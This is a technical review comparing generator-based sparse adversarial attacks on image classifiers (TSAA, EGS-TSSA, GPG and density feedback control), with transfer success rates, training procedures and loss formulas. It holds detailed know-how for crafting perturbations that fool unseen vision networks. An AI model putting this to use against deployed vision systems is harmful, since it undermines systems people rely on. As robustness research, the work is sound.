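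Penalising the perturbation δ directly does not make a generator's perturbations sparse. When He and colleagues removed the position decoder and put the ℓ1 penalty on δ, the trained generator still changed 82.9% of the pixels. In image-by-image attacks, the proximal step sets values to exactly zero, but a generator's weights are updated by gradient descent, which leaves many values of δ close to zero rather than at zero.

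Rounding the scores gives the position decoder no useful gradient, just as choosing the top k pixels does in Sparse-PGD. During training, TSAA therefore rounds each score with a probability of one half. If the scores are (0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the first and third are rounded, the mask is (1, 0.6, 0, 0.1), and gradients reach the decoder only through the second and fourth entries. The third term of the objective pushes the scores towards 0 or 1, so that rounding all of them at test time changes little. Without rounding during training, average success on three unseen networks fell from 65.3% to 33.8%.

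He and colleagues also tested whether the training data explain the good transfer. Generators trained separately on each test image fooled the source model more often than the shared generator did (87.1% compared with 61.2%) but averaged only 44.3% on the unseen networks. Training on many images therefore improves transfer. But PGD0, which optimises the perturbation directly, averaged 18.4% with slightly more pixels, so even a generator trained on one image transferred much better. Convolutional decoders may favour regular patterns that transfer well, although the experiment did not test this.

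### How density affects transfer

He and colleagues varied the weight λ to obtain generators whose perturbations had different densities, and compared them with two dense generators. All the generators used Inception-v3 as the source model and limited each change to 10/255. The last column shows the average over ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-161.

| Generator | Density | Source model | Unseen models |
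|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain (dense) | 99.9% | 98.1% | 89.5% |
| GAP (dense) | 99.0% | 91.6% | 80.3% |
| TSAA | 39.3% | 99.1% | 84.7% |
| TSAA | 27.5% | 97.8% | 67.0% |
| TSAA | 14.5% | 87.7% | 41.6% |
| TSAA | 8.0% | 71.4% | 29.8% |

"Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack" (TSAA) concludes that sparse perturbations can transfer as well as dense ones. This holds at a density of 39%, where TSAA falls between the two dense generators, but at 14.5% its success is about half of theirs. Reducing the density also hurts transfer before it hurts success on the source model. Going from 39% to 28% lowers success by 18 points on the unseen networks and by about one point on the source.

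These perturbations differ in size as well as density. With the same limit on each change, the maximum ℓ2 size of a perturbation that covers 14.5% of the pixels is only 38% of the maximum for one that covers them all. When He and colleagues removed the limit, TSAA changed just 0.46% of the pixels and averaged 65.3% on the same unseen networks. The maximum ℓ2 size was then about 4.5 times as high as at 14.5% density with the limit. A generator can therefore make up for changing fewer pixels by changing each one more, but this makes the changes more visible. He and colleagues say that sparse perturbations of this kind are visible.

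TSAA's advantage also depends on the pair of networks. When attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 with the 10/255 limit, TSAA succeeded 9.2% of the time and PGD0 11.4%. He and colleagues suggest that this may be because the two networks use different image sizes. Targeted attacks transferred poorly when the target class was "vulture", succeeding no more than 0.4% of the time on any unseen network, and somewhat better when it was "bubble", at 4% to 10%.

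### Choosing blocks by feature importance

TSAA penalises the number of changed pixels but not their arrangement. *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training* (Ming, Ren and colleagues, 2024) adds a group structure. Its method, EGS-TSSA, is meant to move the changes to regions that matter for classification, in the hope that different networks rely on the same regions.

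*Supplementary Materials for "Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack"* (2024) describes an initial approach that added a group lasso penalty on the mask to the ℓ1 penalty, but gradient descent did not produce whole blocks of zeros. The paper explains that even if the group term would bring a block exactly to zero, the ℓ1 term in the same update pushes its values past zero. The group term alone would rarely land on zero either, because its gradient has a fixed length. For example, if a block has an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 and the step has a length of 0.08, the block ends up with a norm of 0.03 and the opposite sign, whereas a proximal step would have stopped at zero.

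EGS-TSSA therefore selects the blocks directly. It divides the image into square blocks, 13 by 13 pixels for Inception-v3 and 8 by 8 for ResNet-50, and ranks them by the ℓ2 norm of a class activation map within each block. The map weights each channel of an intermediate layer in the source model by the sum of that channel's gradients. The group mask c is 1 in the k highest-ranked blocks and 0 elsewhere. Ming and colleagues found that keeping 60% of the blocks worked best.

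This is a loose kind of group sparsity. At a density of 10%, the changes could be spread evenly over the allowed blocks, altering about one in six of their pixels, whereas StrAttack left most blocks untouched. The source model's activations on the clean image determine which blocks are allowed, so the attack loss has no influence on the selection. Since the ranking uses an ℓ2 norm, a block with strongly negative values, which count against the class, ranks as high as one with strongly positive values.

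The group mask enters training through the rounding step. EGS-TSSA leaves some scores unrounded at random, as TSAA does, but multiplies the others by c before comparing them with the threshold, so any rounded score outside the chosen blocks becomes 0. An additional loss then pulls the scores towards the rounded mask. Its "hard" version applies only inside the chosen blocks. The "soft" version adds

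‖(1 − c) ⊙ s‖₂²,

which shrinks the scores outside them. Ming and colleagues nevertheless describe the soft version as having more freedom outside the blocks, and their example images show more scattered changes with it. It also transferred better on average.

Ming and colleagues train the generator in two stages, because a penalty on the number of changed pixels from the start made the perturbation vanish within a few iterations. The penalty was so large relative to the attack loss that removing every change was the quickest way to lower the total. The first stage therefore omits this penalty and uses only mild guidance from the group mask. The second adds the ℓ1 penalty and strengthens the guidance. At test time, they also use the group mask to match the density of the other attacks.

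### Transfer with and without the blocks

The table compares the soft version of EGS-TSSA with TSAA at a limit of 10/255. The fourth column gives success on ResNet-50 when the source is Inception-v3, and vice versa.

| Source and attack | Density | Source model | Other source network | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 | Mean of unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, TSAA | 14.5% | 87.7% | 45.3% | 50.4% | 29.0% | 41.6% |
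| Inception-v3, EGS-TSSA | 14.1% | 91.7% | 47.4% | 57.2% | 39.3% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-50, TSAA | 10.5% | 72.9% | 9.2% | 39.5% | 51.2% | 33.3% |
| ResNet-50, EGS-TSSA | 10.5% | 91.3% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 44.9% | 39.1% |

Average transfer success rises by about six percentage points with either source model, at nearly the same density. The exception is DenseNet-161, where success falls from 51.2% to 44.9% when the source is ResNet-50. Ming and colleagues say the new pattern suits VGG-16 better than DenseNet-161, but this mostly restates the result.

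The block structure may not account for the whole gain. EGS-TSSA also differs from TSAA in its training stages and losses, and it is a stronger attack in general, since its success on the ResNet-50 source is 18 points higher. Without a limit on each change, the average gains are smaller, at 1.9 points from Inception-v3 and 4.7 points from ResNet-50.

Transfer to transformers is weak. Even with no limit on the size of each change, EGS-TSSA averaged 18.4% on four transformers when transferred from Inception-v3 and 14.1% from ResNet-50, compared with 16.4% and 11.4% for TSAA. With Inception-v3, most of the improvement over TSAA came from ViT-S/32, while the other three transformers gained less than one percentage point each. Ming and colleagues suggest that transformers break up the perturbation's structure when they divide the image into patches, but did not test this.

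These generators seem to learn a texture that several networks associate with the same class, whatever the photograph shows. When trained against Inception-v3, both TSAA and EGS-TSSA most often changed the label to "spider web", on Inception-v3 and on all three unseen networks. When trained against ResNet-50, TSAA most often changed it to "jigsaw puzzle" on all four. A shared texture could explain why TSAA can fool an unseen network more often than its source. With no limit on the size of each change, TSAA trained against Inception-v3 fooled VGG-16 85.9% of the time and Inception-v3 itself 61.2% of the time.

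EGS-TSSA changed this pattern on ResNet-50. TSAA had placed most of its changes near the edge of the image, away from the regions most important to its source model's predictions. EGS-TSSA moved them to those regions, and no single label dominated any more. Average transfer improved, but TSAA's results show that a perturbation can transfer reasonably well without lying on the object. "Bubble" became the most common label on two of the four networks. It was also the only target class in Ming and colleagues' targeted tests, so their improvement from 7.7% to 37.7% with an Inception-v3 source may not extend to classes that the texture does not resemble.

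Ming and colleagues also conclude that their structure makes perturbations less perceptible, and in the supplement they call the attacked images undetectable. They support this with example pictures, including some with no limit on each change, but report no perceptual score or test with viewers.

### Controlling density during training

The density of a generator's perturbations depends on the weight λ, but researchers can't tell in advance what density a given weight will produce. The relationship also shifts as the generator learns. Researchers usually train with one weight, measure the density, and adjust the weight for a final round of training.

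GPG, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2026, follows this procedure. According to Song and Jung, it improves transfer by training the generator's proposed changes to resemble perturbations that projected gradient ascent produces for particular classes. This guides the strength and sign of the changes, whereas EGS-TSSA guides their position.

Song and Jung's own method, density feedback control, instead adjusts λ after every pass through the training data. Let d be the average density during that pass and d* the target. The update is

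e = (d − d*) / d*,
v ← (1 − c) · v + g · e,
λ ← max(0, λ + v).

When the generator changes too many pixels, the error e is positive and λ rises. The velocity v carries part of the previous adjustment forward, and c controls how quickly that part fades. The gain g is λ's starting value rounded down to a power of ten. The architecture and the losses stay the same.

With a target density of 10%, c = 0.5, and a starting weight and gain of 1 (in units of 0.0001), a first density of 30% gives e = 2, so v becomes 2 and λ rises to 3. If the density then falls to 12%, e is 0.2, but half of the old velocity remains, so v is 1.2 and λ rises to 4.2. This may push the density below the target. At 4%, e is −0.6, v falls to zero and λ stops rising. If the density stays there, λ starts to fall. In Song and Jung's experiment with GPG and c = 0.5, the density likewise dropped to between 4% and 5% before it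 recovered.

The table gives the average success of three attacks on five unseen convolutional networks and five transformers. Each attack was trained with a ResNet-50 source, a target density of 10% and a limit of 10/255 on each change.

| Attack | Density | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAA, fixed weights | 10.9% | 25.2% | 7.5% |
| TSAA, feedback | 10.0% | 40.8% | 12.7% |
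| GPG, fixed weights | 11.7% | 33.0% | 9.1% |
| GPG, feedback | 10.8% | 42.1% | 13.5% |
| EGS-TSSA, fixed weights | 10.2% | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| EGS-TSSA, feedback | 10.9% | 29.5% | 8.5% |

Feedback improves TSAA and GPG considerably while reducing the number of pixels they change, and TSAA with feedback outperforms GPG without it. But almost all of the gain on convolutional networks comes from two of them, DenseNet-161 and Wide ResNet-50, and the latter closely resembles the source model. On the other three, TSAA's average rises only from 21.7% to 23.2%, and GPG's falls from 24.8% to 24.6%.

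Differences between training runs may also matter. When Song and Jung retrained TSAA with fixed weights, its attacks succeeded on DenseNet-161 28.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in He and colleagues' original tests at about the same density. The two papers may count errors on clean images differently, but the networks classified more than 90% of the original test images correctly, so this cannot explain the 22-point gap. The training schedule or chance probably contributed. Feedback improves transfer to DenseNet-161 by 30 points over the retrained version, but by 8 points over the original figure. On the three unseen networks common to both studies, TSAA with feedback averages 36.6%, below the 39.1% that Ming and colleagues reported for EGS-TSSA.

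Song and Jung acknowledge that their evaluation covers only one source model, one dataset and one target density. They also had to halve the starting weight for TSAA because the default drove its density to zero, so feedback reduces tuning but does not remove the need for it.

Song and Jung followed GPG through training to find out why feedback helps. With fixed weights, the generator dropped 31% to 44% of its pixel positions at each pass. They restored the dropped positions and, in a separate test, added the same number of random ones. During the long middle phase of training, the restored positions raised average success by 5.9 points more than the random ones did. With feedback, the difference was about 3.5 points towards the end of training, so the generator was dropping fewer useful positions. Random additions slightly lowered success in every run with feedback, so more pixels do not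 always improve transfer, even when the limit on each change stays the same.

### Average and per-image budgets

All the densities so far are averages over many images. Suppose an attack changes 4% of the pixels in half of the images and 16% in the other half, for an average density of 10%. If it succeeds mostly on the images where it changes 16%, comparing it with an attack that never changes more than 10% is misleading. PGD0 and Sparse-PGD apply their limit to every image, whereas the generators can use more pixels on difficult images than on easy ones.

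Song and Jung repeated their comparison with a limit on each image, counting every perturbation over the limit as a failure. The table shows averages over all ten unseen networks. In the first column, the generators have no per-image limit, while the other two attacks have their usual 10% limit.

| Attack | Average density near 10% | At most 10% per image | At most 12% per image |
|---|---|---|---|
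| PGD0 | 12.8% | 12.8% | 13.7% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 13.6% | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| TSAA, fixed weights | 16.4% | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| GPG, fixed weights | 21.0% | 8.0% | 13.5% |
| EGS-TSSA, fixed weights | 19.1% | 9.5% | 13.4% |
| TSAA, feedback | 26.7% | 15.7% | 22.2% |
| GPG, feedback | 27.8% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| EGS-TSSA, feedback | 19.0% | 9.0% | 13.3% |

The fixed-weight generators outperform PGD0 when only the average density is limited, but fall behind it when every perturbation must stay within 10%. More than 60% of the perturbations from TSAA and GPG exceed that limit, partly because the two generators' average densities, 10.9% and 11.7% respectively, were above the target. At a limit of 12%, GPG and EGS-TSSA nearly match PGD0, while TSAA remains behind.

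With feedback, the generators lead again, although GPG is only 0.1 points ahead of Sparse-PGD at the 10% limit. TSAA and GPG still lose 11 to 14 points when the strict limit applies, because the method controls only the average density. Song and Jung suggest basing the feedback on a high percentile of the densities instead.

The strict count may underestimate what a generator can do, because it treats every perturbation over the pixel limit as a failure. An attacker could drop the pixels that the position decoder scored lowest until the perturbation met the limit, and some of these trimmed perturbations would probably still work.

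### A test of the group structure

Song and Jung's experiments come close to a direct test of EGS-TSSA's blocks, because they trained versions with and without the group mask on the same source model and for the same number of passes. To see why success under the 10% limit changed, they divided the difference between two attacks into two parts. For each image, let b be 1 if the perturbation is within the limit and 0 otherwise, and let s be 1 if it fools the unseen model and 0 otherwise. Only images with b · s = 1 count as successes. If the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two attacks, the change on each image is

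b₂s₂ − b₁s₁ = (b₂ − b₁)(s₁ + s₂)/2 + (s₂ − s₁)(b₁ + b₂)/2.

The first part reflects whether the perturbation meets the limit, and the second whether it fools the model. If both perturbations fool the model but only the new one meets the limit, the whole gain counts toward the first part. If the old one neither meets the limit nor fools the model and the new one does both, the gain is split equally between the two parts.

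The table gives the results, averaged over the ten unseen networks. Changes are in percentage points.

| Training | Without group mask | With group mask | Change | From meeting the limit | From fooling the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 6.4% | 9.5% | +3.07 | +2.14 | +0.93 |
| Feedback | 15.7% | 9.0% | −6.76 | −1.56 | −5.20 |

With fixed weights, about 70% of the group mask's benefit comes from raising the share of perturbations that meet the limit from 37.4% to 48.9%. An attacker could get this part of the benefit without group structure, by controlling density directly. When Song and Jung judged the attacks by average density instead, the mask still raised success by 4.0 points on convolutional networks and 1.4 on transformers, and the attacks changed slightly fewer pixels.

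With feedback, the mask makes the attack worse, mostly because some perturbations no longer fool the unseen model. Song and Jung explain that feedback can change how many pixels the generator uses, but not which blocks it can use. As λ falls, an unrestricted generator can add useful pixels anywhere, whereas EGS-TSSA can add them only inside its chosen blocks.

Song and Jung checked this by evaluating EGS-TSSA's perturbations before and after applying the group mask, with recently abandoned positions restored in both cases. Before the mask, the version trained with feedback averaged 25.4% and the fixed-weight version 22.4%. After the mask, the averages were 16.7% and 17.2%. The improvement from feedback therefore lay outside the chosen blocks. This supports the explanation, but removing the mask also lets the attack change more pixels, and they don't report the densities in this test.

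The group mask's effect varies by network. Without a per-image limit, adding the mask to TSAA with feedback lowers success from 75.3% to 39.4% on Wide ResNet-50 and from 59.1% to 34.5% on DenseNet-161, but raises it from 38.6% to 45.1% on VGG-16 and from 11.9% to 15.0% on Inception-v3. Success falls most on the two networks where feedback had raised it most. If those gains depended partly on a favourable training run, the apparent drop from adding the mask does too.

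Besides the mask, the two versions differed in their feedback gain and losses. TSAA's gain was a tenth of EGS-TSSA's because it started from a lower weight, and EGS-TSSA kept its own additional loss. To test the blocks alone, researchers would need to train both versions several times with the same feedback settings and losses. They could also replace the important blocks with an equal number of randomly chosen ones, to see whether any effect comes from the blocks' importance or from having fewer positions to choose from.
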